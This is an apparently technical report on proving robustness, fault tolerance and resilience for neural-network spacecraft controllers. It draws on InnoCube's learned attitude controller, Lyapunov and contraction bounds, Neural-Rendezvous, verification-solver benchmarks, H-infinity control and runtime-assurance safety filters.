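# Resilience guarantees for learned spacecraft controllers, alone and in fleets

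## What can go wrong in orbit, and what a guarantee has to state

Attitude control means turning a spacecraft to a chosen direction and holding it there, so that the antenna faces the ground and the solar panels face the Sun. For most of the space age, engineers have written the control rule by hand from the equations of motion. Small satellites have recently begun to fly with learned controllers instead. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn measurements into actuator commands. Engineers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network through trial and error in a simulator to maximize a numerical reward.

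A guarantee for such a controller is a claim that, under stated assumptions, some property, such as pointing to within one degree, holds for every case in a stated set or with a stated probability. The hard cases are those in which a component breaks, a sensor gives false data or somebody interferes. These cases arise for fleets as well as single craft, but a guarantee for a fleet can rely only on what can be guaranteed for each member, so this report covers single satellites first.

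### The control loop

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes its control loop. Once a second, a gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is turning. Software adds up these rates to estimate the satellite's state, which consists of the direction it points and its turning rate. The controller compares this estimate with the target and computes a command for three reaction wheels. These are motor-driven flywheels, and speeding one up turns the satellite the other way. Magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, help to slow the wheels down. Spacecraft that change their orbit or dock also carry thrusters.

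Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of faults in computer-controlled machinery, writes the loop in a general form:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))
y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))
u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

Here x is the true state at step k, u the command, y the measurement and r the target, while w disturbs the motion and v disturbs the measurement. The controller π uses the estimate x̂, never the true state x. Problems can arise in any of the functions or signals, or in the timing.

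### A satellite with one axis

In three dimensions Euler's equation governs the rotation, and it contains a term that couples the axes. For a satellite that turns about one principal axis that term vanishes, which leaves

J·α = u + d

where J is the moment of inertia (resistance to being turned), α the angular acceleration, u the torque that the wheel applies to the satellite and d the disturbance torque. Rounded values from InnoCube make it concrete: J is 0.042 kg·m², the wheel delivers at most 2,000 micronewton-metres (µN·m), and it can absorb 30,000 µN·m·s of angular momentum before it reaches top speed. At full torque the satellite gains 2.7 degrees per second every second.

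In the simplified one-axis form, InnoCube's original controller applies 35 µN·m of torque against each degree of pointing error and 260 µN·m against each degree per second of rotation. With these two numbers and the moment of inertia J, an engineer can prove in half a page that small errors die out and that a constant disturbance of d µN·m leaves a permanent error of d/35 degrees, which would be smaller if the controller applied more torque per degree of error.

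The network that replaced this rule has 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs. It has about 11,000 adjustable numbers, none of which is a stiffness or a damping. After training, it gives the same command for the same input, but nobody can tell from these numbers how it will respond to an untried input. Its behaviour depends on the conditions it was trained under. In training, Djebko and colleagues varied the inertia by 15 per cent either way and started the satellite at up to 5 degrees per second on each axis. They note that neural networks tend to interpolate well and extrapolate badly. The difference between the simulator and the real spacecraft is called the simulation-to-flight gap. On InnoCube, this gap included wheels that ignored all commands for up to about 20 seconds after power-on. The simulator had left this out, so training could not guarantee that the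 controller would cope, although it did.

Surprises are harder to recover from in space. Nobody can bring a satellite back to replace a reaction wheel. InnoCube's operators could communicate with it live for at most about 12 minutes per pass, and signals to a craft between planets are delayed by the time light takes to reach it. Radiation flips bits in memory, which can alter the stored controller as well as stored measurements. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a US Air Force research programme, reports that radiation-hardened processors are often a decade or more behind those on the ground. Onboard processors can usually run a small network without difficulty (InnoCube's 40-megahertz chip needs 38 milliseconds), but they also need capacity for checking algorithms that require more computation.

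### Four mishaps

Sunlight presses on the satellite. On a reflective face of 10 by 30 centimetres, with the pressure centred 2 centimetres from the centre of mass, it produces a torque of roughly 0.005 µN·m. This torque is a disturbance, which is an outside force, torque or error that acts on a spacecraft whose components work as designed. Uncorrected, it would turn the satellite by about 44 degrees in an hour, but the controller cancels it without measurable error, and the wheel could absorb it for more than two months. Other disturbances are much larger. InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic, and in a typical orbital field this produces a torque of about 20 µN·m, several thousand times that from sunlight. The simple controller then settles 0.57 degrees off target, and if the torque kept its direction, the wheel would be full in 25 minutes.

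Now the wheel delivers half the torque the controller commands. A fault is a change that makes a component behave differently from its design, and this type is called loss of effectiveness. The equation becomes J·α = 0.5u + d. The spring is half as stiff, so the same magnetic torque leaves an error of 1.15 degrees.

A thruster that fires by itself is worse. InnoCube has no thrusters, but suppose it had a small one pushing with 10 millinewtons at 15 centimetres from the centre. A misfire would add a torque of 1,500 µN·m that the controller did not command and cannot stop, which is a loss of control authority. The reaction wheel could counter this torque for around 20 seconds, holding the satellite about 43 degrees off target, before reaching its maximum speed. Ten seconds later, the satellite would be turning faster than 20 degrees per second, the limit that InnoCube's operators set partly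 to protect its antenna rods. Misfiring thrusters on the Nauka module left the International Space Station without attitude control for 45 minutes. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) begins with this incident.

The fourth mishap is a sensor fault rather than an actuator fault. Djebko and colleagues found a constant error of 0.76 degrees per second on one gyroscope axis and removed it by calibration. If an error of that size appeared later, in a control loop that estimates attitude only from the gyroscope, the controller would bring the measured rate to zero by turning the satellite at 0.76 degrees per second in the opposite direction. The estimate would then show perfect pointing while the satellite drifted 46 degrees every minute.

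An intruder in the software could add the same false rate on purpose. The false rate would then be an adversarial input, meaning a disturbance, measurement or command that an opponent chooses or that an analyst treats as the worst possible. The equation stays the same, but the opponent can choose the signal's size and timing and make it resemble ordinary noise. In *FDIR for Autonomous Space Systems for Anomalies and Cyberattacks*, Wittal and Czernec simulated attacks on a docking spacecraft's sensors. They warn that different faults can produce the same symptoms even without an attacker.

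Papers differ in what they count as a fault. Bulusu counts attacks as intentional faults and adds a third origin, "control-semantic" faults. In these, every part works but the software's model of the machine is out of date, for instance after a change of payload. For a learned controller, control-semantic faults overlap with the simulation-to-flight gap.

### Robustness, fault tolerance, resilience

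Suppose the pointing error must stay below one degree. The simple controller meets this requirement for every constant torque up to 20 µN·m, as long as the wheel has not reached its speed limit. This is an example of robustness, which means that a property holds for every disturbance or model error within a stated bound, without changing the controller.

With the half-torque wheel the error is 1.15 degrees, so the satellite is not fault tolerant at one degree. Fault tolerance means keeping a property after a fault from a stated list, with or without a change of controller. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, likewise asks for a specified number of failure causes of specified types. A designer could make the satellite tolerant of this fault by making the spring twice as stiff from the start, but a healthy satellite would then overshoot more.

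Or the software could detect the weak wheel after a minute and double every command from then on. The error exceeds one degree for that minute, then falls back to 0.57 degrees within seconds. This satellite is resilient, meaning that it recovers a stated level of function within a stated time after a fault or attack has reduced that function.

The literature often blurs these words, as *Resilient Control* (2020) points out. That paper then proves, within its own formulation, that robustness and resilience optimise different objectives and that many applications need both. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (2022) instead distinguishes them by how predictable an event is and whether it comes from outside. This distinction is useful for planning but poorly suited to a guarantee, because nobody can prove anything about events that nobody has listed. Bouvier and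 Ornik call a system resilient if, for any undesirable inputs and any target state, some admissible control still reaches the target. Their definition includes no drop in function and no deadline (they bound the delay separately), and in the terms used here it describes a kind of fault tolerance. Because usage varies, it is safer to check what a theorem quantifies over than to rely on whether its title says "robust" or "resilient".

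### Fault management and safe mode

Classical fault management, which spacecraft used long before neural networks, compares measurements against fixed limits and across duplicate equipment, identifies the faulty unit, and switches to a spare or to another mode. On EarthCARE, a European Earth-observation satellite, software estimates the friction in each reaction wheel and reacts when it exceeds 45 millinewton-metres. Pandey, Lapicirella and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Advanced AOCS Techniques to Improve Robustness and Reliability of Low-Cost Missions*, found in simulation that a range of smaller friction faults never tripped this limit, and that tripping it interrupts the satellite's mission.

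The last resort is safe mode. The spacecraft stops its normal work, turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground so that people can decide what to do. The Hubble Space Telescope entered safe mode on 23 April 2024 after one of its three gyroscopes gave faulty readings, and was observing again on 29 April, according to NASA (2024). The fault returned on 24 May, and NASA then switched the telescope to a mode that needs only one gyroscope. This was resilience in the sense above, though recovery relied on people and took days.

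Safe mode works only if the craft has a state in which it can wait. InnoCube can reach such a state unusually easily. Its software can switch the controller off, because panels on all its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. A craft approaching a docking port can't wait just by switching off, because if it cuts its thrusters ten metres away, it keeps drifting towards the port.

### The form of a guarantee

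All the claims above have the same form: *for every starting state in X, every disturbance in D and every fault in F, property P holds within time T.* T is a deadline if P requires something to happen eventually, or how long the guarantee lasts if P requires that something never happen. In a robustness claim, F contains only "no fault". In a fault-tolerance claim, F is a list of faults and P is the same before and after the fault. In a resilience claim, P is the recovered level and T is measured from when the fault occurs. The guarantee also covers an opponent if D and F contain everything the opponent can do. A claim that holds with 99 per cent probability over random disturbances does not, because an opponent does not choose disturbances at random.

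For the one-axis satellite with its simple controller and a wheel initially at rest, the sentence might read: "For every start with an error up to 10 degrees and a rate up to 1 degree per second (X), every constant torque up to 20 µN·m (D) and no faults (F), the pointing error stays below 1 degree (P) from 30 seconds to 24 minutes after the start (T)."

A guarantee that omits X also covers a satellite tumbling at 50 degrees per second, but above 41 the wheel cannot absorb the spin under any controller. Without D, the guarantee covers a torque of 40 µN·m, and without F, it covers the half-torque wheel. Either one pushes the error past one degree. If P requires only that the satellite be "stable", a satellite held 43 degrees off target by a firing thruster meets it until the wheel can no longer counter the thruster. That error is acceptable for InnoCube's satellite-navigation experiment, which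 tolerates 90 degrees, but not for its laser-ranging experiment, which tolerates 17.

Authors probably omit T more often than any other part of the guarantee. Here the guarantee ends after 24 minutes because the wheel is full, and a proof that ignores the wheel's capacity would not reveal that limit. For recovery from a fault, the relevant measure is what NASA's draft calls time to criticality, the time from a failure to the effect that irrevocably compromises an objective. If a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second counts as that effect, the misfiring thruster leaves about 30 seconds for recovery, which is too short to wait for a ground station.

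A guarantee also has to state its assumptions. The 30-second figure assumes that the wheel responds at once, so it is false for InnoCube, which has a 20-second dead time, even though the proof is correct. Similarly, Bulusu describes a controller that is provably stable at its assumed sampling rate only until a software task overruns and the delay grows.

### Grounds for a claim

Engineers have four kinds of reason to believe such a guarantee. Only a proof about a model covers every case in X, D and F. Such proofs exist for neural networks too. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues report that researchers in their programme and at Stanford proved that a network would dock a simulated spacecraft, moving in two dimensions, from anywhere in a bounded region and never too fast. They add that the method is limited to small input-output networks and fairly simple dynamics. The proof also applies to a real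 spacecraft only as far as the model's equations describe it.

Enforcing safety during operation avoids the need to analyse the network. A safety filter, also called runtime assurance, checks each command and changes any that would take the spacecraft out of a safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call safe mode a "rudimentary form" of the idea. The guarantee applies to the filter, whichever controller it is used with. It covers only what the filter enforces, so a satellite can stay safe and never complete its task. It also depends on the sensors. InnoCube's monitor shuts the controller down above 20 degrees per second, but if it reads that rate from a gyroscope stuck at zero, it will not trigger.

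Trials give a statistical bound on the chance of failure. If n independent trials all succeed, that chance is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, or 0.3 per cent for a thousand trials. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, ran thousands of simple simulations before a flight test, then ten with the flight processor in the loop and eight with flight hardware. Ten clean runs would show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent, and eight that it is below 31 per cent, at the same confidence. Even these bounds are too favourable, because the processor tests uncovered a calculation error and the team changed the controller between versions. The tests were meant to catch such errors and did so well, but so few realistic runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

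Only a demonstration in flight provides evidence that includes the effects the modellers overlooked. The first for a learned attitude controller took place on InnoCube in October 2025, and the 2026 paper reports another on a somewhat larger satellite. Each shows that P held for the starting states and disturbances that occurred during that demonstration. As for F, the second team had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults, even in its hardware tests on the ground.

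## Proving that a learned controller withstands bounded disturbances

Engineers can prove, without solving the equations of motion, that a controlled satellite settles on its target. Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, showed in 1892 that it is enough to find a function V of the state that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else and decreases along every possible motion. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. For a ball rolling with friction in a bowl, V can be the ball's energy, which decreases until the ball rests at the bottom.

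InnoCube's original controller acts like a spring and a damper, so energy is the natural candidate there too:

V = ½·J·ω² + ½·k·θ²

Here θ is the pointing error, ω is the turning rate and k is the torque per unit of error. Damping reduces this energy whenever the satellite turns. V momentarily stops falling when the satellite is off target but not turning, but adding a small term in θ·ω to V keeps it falling then too. There is no such obvious V for a network with 11,000 adjustable numbers, so engineers often start from a simple control law with a known V and work out how far the network may differ from it.

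### The error bound

Let x be the pointing error in degrees, and suppose that a fast inner loop turns the satellite at whatever rate the controller commands. The controller commands a rate of −a·x, and disturbances add an unwanted rate d of at most D in either direction:

x' = −a·x + d, with |d| ≤ D

When |x| exceeds D/a, the pull towards the target is stronger than the worst disturbance, so the error shrinks. Solving for the worst case gives

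|x(t)| ≤ e^(−a·t)·|x(0)| + (D/a)·(1 − e^(−a·t))

With a = 0.1 per second and D = 0.01 degrees per second, the error settles to at most 0.1 degrees. A satellite that starts 5 degrees off target is within 0.12 degrees after a minute. The disturbance may vary in any way within its limit, so the bound also covers an opponent who chooses d from moment to moment. The bound assumes that the controller knows x. An estimate wrong by up to s degrees adds up to a·s to the disturbance, which adds up to s degrees to the final error.

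A system is input-to-state stable if it has a bound of this form, in which one term fades with time and the other depends only on the size of the disturbance. This is a stronger property than settling when undisturbed. If the satellite can turn at no more than 0.5 degrees per second, it still settles from any starting error when undisturbed, but a persistent unwanted rate of 0.6 degrees per second increases the error faster than the satellite can correct it.

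Now a network replaces the law −a·x. Suppose that its command never differs from that law by more than e0 + e1·|x|, where e0 is an error that remains even on target and e1 is the part that grows with distance. In the worst case the whole difference pushes outwards, which weakens the pull from a to a − e1 and adds e0 to the disturbance. The error then settles to at most

(D + e0) / (a − e1)

For e0 = 0.005 degrees per second and e1 = 0.02 per second, the error bound is 0.015/0.08, or about 0.19 degrees, nearly double the bound without the network. With e0 unchanged, the bound rises to 0.3 degrees at e1 = 0.05 per second and 1.5 degrees at e1 = 0.09 per second.

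When e1 reaches a, the bound disappears. The network may then cancel the entire pull, and the error could grow by 0.015 degrees per second, almost a degree a minute. For larger e1 it could grow exponentially. A network with e1 equal to a might still work well, because the bound depends only on the size of its departures from the law, and these may happen to point towards the target.

### Contraction and the general form

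Lyapunov's method measures error from a target. When the target moves, as it does for a satellite tracking a ground station, it is easier to compare two motions with each other. If two copies of the satellite above start with different errors and undergo the same disturbance, the gap between them shrinks exponentially at rate a, whatever the disturbance is. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially in this way. If one trajectory is the ideal motion and the other is the disturbed one, the bound D/a follows as before.

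With several state variables, the gap may shrink only if one measures distance suitably. The measure is a matrix M that weighs the variables against each other, and the squared gap between two neighbouring states is δxᵀ·M·δx. For dynamics x' = f(x, t) with A = ∂f/∂x, the system contracts at rate a if

M' + M·A + Aᵀ·M ≤ −2a·M

holds in every state, as an inequality between matrices. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, a tutorial, show how to search for M by convex optimization, a class of problem that computers solve reliably. Their way of dealing with a neural network is to treat its error as one more outside disturbance. The final distance from the ideal trajectory is then proportional to the learning error.

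Let κ² be the ratio between the largest and smallest weights (eigenvalues) that M ever assigns. The scalar argument carries over, with κ as the price of measuring distance through M:

final distance ≤ κ·(D + e0) / (a − κ·e1)

In the scalar example, κ is 1. If κ rises to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.5 degrees, and if κ rises to 5, there is no bound. One of the optimization methods in the tutorial therefore includes this ratio in the objective it minimizes.

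The error bound can be loose even without a network, as InnoCube's simple controller shows. On one axis, the state consists of an angle and a rate, and the gap between two motions can shrink at up to 0.177 per second. A contraction proof at that rate guarantees a final pointing error below 1.2 degrees for any torque within 20 micronewton-metres, the size of the satellite's magnetic torque. Because the system is linear, one can also calculate the exact worst case, 0.59 degrees. The satellite therefore meets a one-degree requirement against all these torques, as long as its wheel does not reach its maximum speed, but this proof does not establish that. A better choice of M might narrow the difference.

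### Neural-Rendezvous

The most complete application of these ideas to a spacecraft is *Neural-Rendezvous* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2022), a method for meeting an interstellar object such as 'Oumuamua, which passed through the solar system in 2017. Encounter speeds exceed tens of kilometres per second and the object's orbit is poorly known, so the craft has to steer itself during the last day. Tsukamoto and colleagues began with model predictive control, which replans the whole remaining flight at every step and took about 2,000 seconds per step on a laptop. They then trained a network to imitate the planner, using 10,000 examples from 399 simulated objects. The network takes 57 microseconds per step.

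The training method caps the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. This cap makes it possible to bound the error between examples. If the planner has a Lipschitz constant as well, the network differs from it by at most

ε + r·(L_network + L_planner)

where ε is the largest error on any training example and r the distance to the nearest example. Tsukamoto and colleagues concede that the result still suffers from the usual problem of generalization, because r grows away from the examples, and that engineers may have to find by experiment where the planner is Lipschitz at all. Some planners are not, for example those that command sudden impulses.

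The scalar satellite shows how r affects the guaranteed pointing error. Let both Lipschitz constants be 0.1 per second and the training error 0.005 degrees per second. With examples one degree apart, no state is more than half a degree from an example, so the network's error may reach 0.105 degrees per second and the guaranteed pointing error is 1.15 degrees. Spacing the examples a tenth of a degree apart reduces the guaranteed pointing error to 0.25 degrees. Such close spacing is easy with one variable, but the Neural-Rendezvous network has 14 inputs, and 10,000 examples on a regular grid would provide fewer than two values for each.

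This bound on the commands would not keep the craft near its planned path, because when navigation is uncertain, the guaranteed limit on the distance between the learned and planned trajectories grows exponentially with time. So the team added a tracking law with a known Lyapunov function. The network first supplies a desired trajectory that ends at the target. At each moment, the tracking law changes the network's command by the smallest amount that makes the function fall at a set rate. If the function already falls fast enough, the command stays unchanged. The stability proof relies on this law and holds however the network was trained.

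Its conclusion is a bound on the *expected* distance from the aim point at the encounter, which holds with a stated probability. The proof needs the navigation error to stay within a region where the navigation software works, and its expected size to stay below a known curve. It also needs the correction to be Lipschitz inside a tube around the desired trajectory, and the tube to be wide compared with the navigation error. Each condition can fail, and the final probability is a product:

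(1 − ε_exit)·(1 − ε_est)·(1 − ε_err)·(1 − 1/k)

The three ε terms are the chances that the craft leaves the tube, that the navigation error leaves its valid region, and that this error grows again after becoming small. When the tracking law takes over, the navigation error may be up to k times its expected size. If each ε is 1 per cent and k is 10, the product is 87 per cent. Raising the last factor alone to 99 per cent requires k = 100, and therefore a tube radius at least 200 times the expected navigation error. Even when the conditions hold, an expected miss of 1 kilometre implies only a 90 per cent probability that the miss is below 10 kilometres.

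The controller did much better in simulation than one would expect from these figures. With the tracking law, the network's miss, averaged over ten runs per object, was at most 0.2 kilometres for 99 of 100 objects not used in training. Without the law, it came within 1 kilometre for 86 of them. Compared with the full planner using the same feedback, the network with the law missed by less than 0.01 per cent more and used 5.5 per cent more fuel. One step took 0.8 milliseconds.

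Two details limit the conclusions. The team assumed that the navigation error shrinks exponentially, to roughly 10 kilometres along the track by the end. The final miss was fifty times smaller, which suggests that the simulated errors averaged out over many steps, as a constant bias would not. Also, one of the two decay rates in the proof was 8.9×10⁻⁷ per second, a time constant of 13 days, but the tracking law was active for less than 17 hours. Over that time, the proof guarantees only about a 5 per cent reduction in the part of the starting error that decays at this rate. The general theorem also leaves out thrust limits, although the paper explains how to add simple ones.

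The team then flew scaled-down versions of 25 of the trajectories with a thruster-driven craft that floats on air bearings over a flat floor. All 25 stayed within the scaled error bound. Cameras tracked the craft's position, and the team added the navigation uncertainty artificially. The tests are therefore evidence about the thrusters and command timing, but much less about navigation in space.

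### How far the error bound reaches

All these arguments assume that the bound on the network's error holds everywhere the spacecraft goes. Engineers can usually establish the bound only in some region, so they also have to prove that the spacecraft stays there. Suppose that e0 and e1 from the scalar example are valid up to 5 degrees. At 5 degrees the network still turns the satellite back at 0.395 degrees per second or more, so no smaller unwanted rate can push it out of the region. A larger rate can if it lasts long enough, and the proof does not apply outside the region. With several variables the check is harder, because a satellite may leave the region on its way to a final state well inside it. Engineers then use a level set of V, meaning all states where V is below some value. If V can only fall, a satellite that starts in this set never leaves it.

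Testing the network at many states and taking the largest error as the bound gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. A thousand samples without a violation still leave room for violations in up to 0.3 per cent of states, weighted by how likely the tester was to draw them. Violations could be more frequent in flight, because the controller may repeatedly steer the craft into states that the tester rarely drew.

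Sampling can miss a small region where the controller fails. Suppose the network commands zero in a strip a hundredth of a degree wide at 2 degrees of error, where the simple law would command a return at 0.2 degrees per second. A thousand states drawn uniformly at random from −5 to 5 degrees have a 37 per cent chance of missing the strip. If the network acts continuously and nothing disturbs the satellite, every approach from above 2 degrees stops there. A Lipschitz cap of 0.1 per second rules out such a strip, because the command could hardly change over so short a distance. Samples amount to a proof only when combined with a cap derived from the network's weights. A cap estimated from further samples is not enough, because those samples could also miss the strip.

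### Certificates that a solver checks

Software can also check all the states between the samples. Engineers train the controller together with a second function, often also a network, meant to serve as V. Training alone doesn't prove anything about V, so a separate program, the solver, must then show that V falls in every state of a region.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, a 2024 paper, describes how the solver α,β-CROWN does this. At each point in a box of states, either V must fall or the point must lie outside a chosen level set of V. The solver computes guaranteed bounds on the change in V and on V itself over the whole box. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, it splits the box into smaller ones and checks each. Repeating the check with larger and smaller level sets gives the largest region the solver can certify, which is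 the set X of starting states that the guarantee covers.

The procedure can be worked by hand for the scalar satellite. At error x, the simple law changes the error at a rate of −0.1x, and the network's departure from that law and the disturbance together add at most 0.015 + 0.02x. To prove that the sum is negative from 0.2 to 5 degrees, a solver might first bound the two parts separately over the whole range. The law contributes at most −0.02 and the rest at most 0.115, so the sum could be positive and the check fails. If the range is cut at 0.24, 0.44 and 1.4 degrees, the same calculation succeeds on all four pieces. The narrowest piece is next to the target, where the law's correction is weakest. For this reason, the 2024 work changed the solver's splitting rule to favour cuts near the target. With six state variables, three angles and three rates, the solver would need 4,096 boxes if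 each variable required four pieces.

V can't fall at the target, because it is already zero there. A tutorial on the same solver, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), therefore applies the condition only in a shell, c1 ≤ V ≤ c2, which excludes the innermost states. Such a proof shows that the satellite reaches the inner region and stays there, but not that it comes to rest. In the scalar example, the shell could start no closer to the target than 0.19 degrees, the error bound found above. To cover disturbances, the solver must also treat d as a variable, which enlarges the search.

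### Reachable sets and the docking benchmark

When a network is already trained and no V is known for it, the remaining option is to compute every state the spacecraft could reach after one step, then after two, and so on, and check each of these reachable sets against the requirement. Programs can't represent the exact sets, so they compute larger ones that are guaranteed to contain them. If the larger sets meet the requirement, the spacecraft does too; otherwise the result is "unknown".

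The enlargements add up over time. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the error each second, and the satellite starts somewhere within 1 degree of its target. After 40 seconds it is within 0.015 degrees. A program that bounds the command separately and then adds it to the bounds on the angle doesn't record which command belongs to which angle, so it has to allow for the command pushing the wrong way. Its set grows by a tenth each second and reaches 45 degrees after 40 seconds. Better programs keep the connection between state and command. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) also aims to do this, and one of its test cases is a docking spacecraft.

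That test case comes from a yearly competition for verification programs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another in two dimensions. The model uses a linear approximation of orbital motion and includes no disturbance. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the craft's thrust once a second. The craft starts between 70 and 106 metres away along each axis, with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second along each. For 40 seconds, its speed must not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between the two craft.

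No program proved this for the full docking problem in 2026. CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, stopped after 95 seconds because its reachable set grew too large, although simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach also returned "unknown" for the full problem, but succeeded after its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which left a quarter of the starting states by volume. The result lists for the other two programs, CROWN-Reach and immrax, don't include docking.

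Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, which is unique in the competition. The small margin for error at the start seems to be another reason. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so a program that overestimates the initial speed by more than 7 millimetres per second can't complete the proof. When the starting speeds are halved, the margin is about 200 millimetres per second.

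This benchmark prescribes one particular network, set of starts and speed limit, so the docking proof that Hobbs and colleagues report does not settle it. Network size alone does not explain the failure. In the same competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than 8 seconds to verify an attitude controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same as InnoCube's. But they proved only that a tumbling body avoids one small unsafe region for 3 seconds, from starting ranges 0.01 wide in each of six variables. An operator would want a proof that covers minutes of operation and any starting state. Across all 12 benchmarks, no controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, while InnoCube's has 39 inputs. The set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025 to 2026.

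A network's training can affect verification time more than its size does. CORA needed 412 seconds to analyze a conventionally trained navigation controller and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size whose training included the uncertainty in the state. The result also depends on how a program models the controller's timing. Three programs proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, but Immrax found a violation for the same network because it models the controller as acting continuously instead of once every 0.05 seconds.

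### The disturbance as an opponent

Classical control has a design method that includes the worst disturbance from the start. H-infinity control treats the problem as a game, in which the controller chooses u to keep a cost low and an opponent chooses d to drive it up. The opponent pays for every disturbance at a price γ²:

∫ (|z|² − γ²·|d|²) dt

The signal z contains whatever the designer wants to keep small, usually the error and the control effort. If the controller keeps this integral at or below zero when the satellite starts on target, the energy of z never exceeds γ² times the energy of the disturbance. "Energy" means the square of the signal added up over time. A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee.

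For a satellite with x' = u + d, suppose the designer minimizes the squared error plus 100 times the squared command, accumulated over time. Without an opponent, the best law is u = −0.1x, the law used above. At γ = 12.5 seconds, the best law is stiffer, u = −0.167x, and the opponent's best reply is to push outwards with d = 0.107x. At γ = 10 seconds or less, the game has no solution, so no controller can guarantee a γ that small.

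Unlike the error bound, this guarantee limits the total error over time, so a long series of small errors can count the same as a brief large one. It therefore does not directly ensure that the error stays within one degree at all times. Computers routinely find the best control law for linear models. For nonlinear models, the designer has to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, a partial differential inequality that takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows. In their contraction tutorial, Tsukamoto and colleagues show how to replace it with a matrix inequality like the one for M.

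A trained network does not solve any such game, so it lacks that optimality, but engineers can still try to prove the gain inequality for it after training. The simplest tool is the small-gain theorem, which applies to a loop of two parts that each amplify signals by at most a known factor. If the product of the two factors is below 1, a disturbance cannot build up as it goes round the loop. In the scalar example, the simple law and the satellite together amplify signals by at most 1/a, and the difference between the network and that law amplifies them by at most its Lipschitz constant L. The loop is therefore safe if L/a is below 1, which is the earlier condition on e1 in another form.

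This test scales to large networks because it uses only L from the network. But L doesn't distinguish departures from the simple law that help from those that hurt, so the test can reject a good controller. If the network adds an extra pull of 0.15x towards the target, its departure has L = 0.15, so L/a is 1.5 and the test fails, although the satellite now returns to its target two and a half times as fast. Estimating L makes the test stricter still. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid estimate, but if each of four layers can at most double a signal, the estimate allows for an amplification of 16, which the whole network may never come near.

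At the other extreme, a certificate can describe every neuron and how it interacts with the spacecraft. Such certificates are tighter, but they require a matrix inequality that grows with the total number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that includes the small-gain test as a special case. The size of its main inequality depends only on the width of the last two layers, however deep the network is. The method compares pairs of trajectories, as in contraction, because the constant terms inside a network can shift the resting point or remove it. For spacecraft, the reduction in size may be modest, because the docking network has only two hidden layers and the inequality still depends on the width of both.

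The method requires a linear model of the spacecraft and a block that represents everything uncertain about it. Wang and colleagues write that this block can include actuator saturation, delays and unmodelled dynamics. A designer could also include a fault, as long as someone has anticipated it and stated its limits.

### When a fault changes the model

In the scalar example, the guaranteed error of 0.19 degrees assumes that the satellite turns as commanded. If it delivers only half of each command, the pull towards the target halves while the disturbance stays the same, and the bound becomes 0.0125/0.04, or 0.31 degrees. A designer who expects this fault can prove in advance that the 0.31-degree bound holds for every effectiveness between 50 and 100 per cent. The satellite then tolerates the fault within that bound without any change of controller. However, the guarantee is also weaker for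 the healthy satellite. Adapting the controller after the fault is one way to avoid this.

If a fault is outside the list, the proof is still correct but does not apply. For example, if a software update reverses the sign of the commands, the control law drives the satellite away from its target, and a large error grows by roughly a tenth every second. A fault may also give the network combinations of measurements that never occurred in training, such as a strong command followed by hardly any rotation. The limits e0 and e1 may then fail along with the model, just when the disturbance is largest.

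A proof that uses the true state also no longer holds when a sensor fails. If the gyroscope has a constant error like InnoCube's and the satellite has no other source of attitude data, a Lyapunov function that the software computes from its own estimate falls as the proof requires, even as the satellite drifts away from its target.

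## Safety filters and backup controllers

Every proof in the previous section needs some fact about the network, such as how far it departs from a simple law. Engineers can do without such facts if they check each command before it reaches the actuators. In May 2016 such a system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn in an F-16. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It had no model of the pilot and used only the terrain and the recovery manoeuvre that the aircraft could perform. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such safety filters, begins with this rescue.

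### Safety without analysing the policy

Suppose a spacecraft approaches another at 2 m/s from 50 metres away and can brake at no more than 0.01 m/s². It needs 200 metres to stop, so no command can prevent a collision. A safe set excludes such states. It contains only states from which at least one available command keeps the craft inside the set.

The filter passes any command that would keep the craft in this set and replaces any other command with one that would. The set is defined so that such a command always exists, so a craft that starts in the set stays in it at every later step.

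This argument holds for any source of commands, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. They must instead verify the safe set, the model used to compute it and the filter's software. In the form used earlier for guarantees, P is "the craft stays in the safe set" and T has no limit, but D and F contain only the disturbances and faults that the designer allowed for when computing the set.

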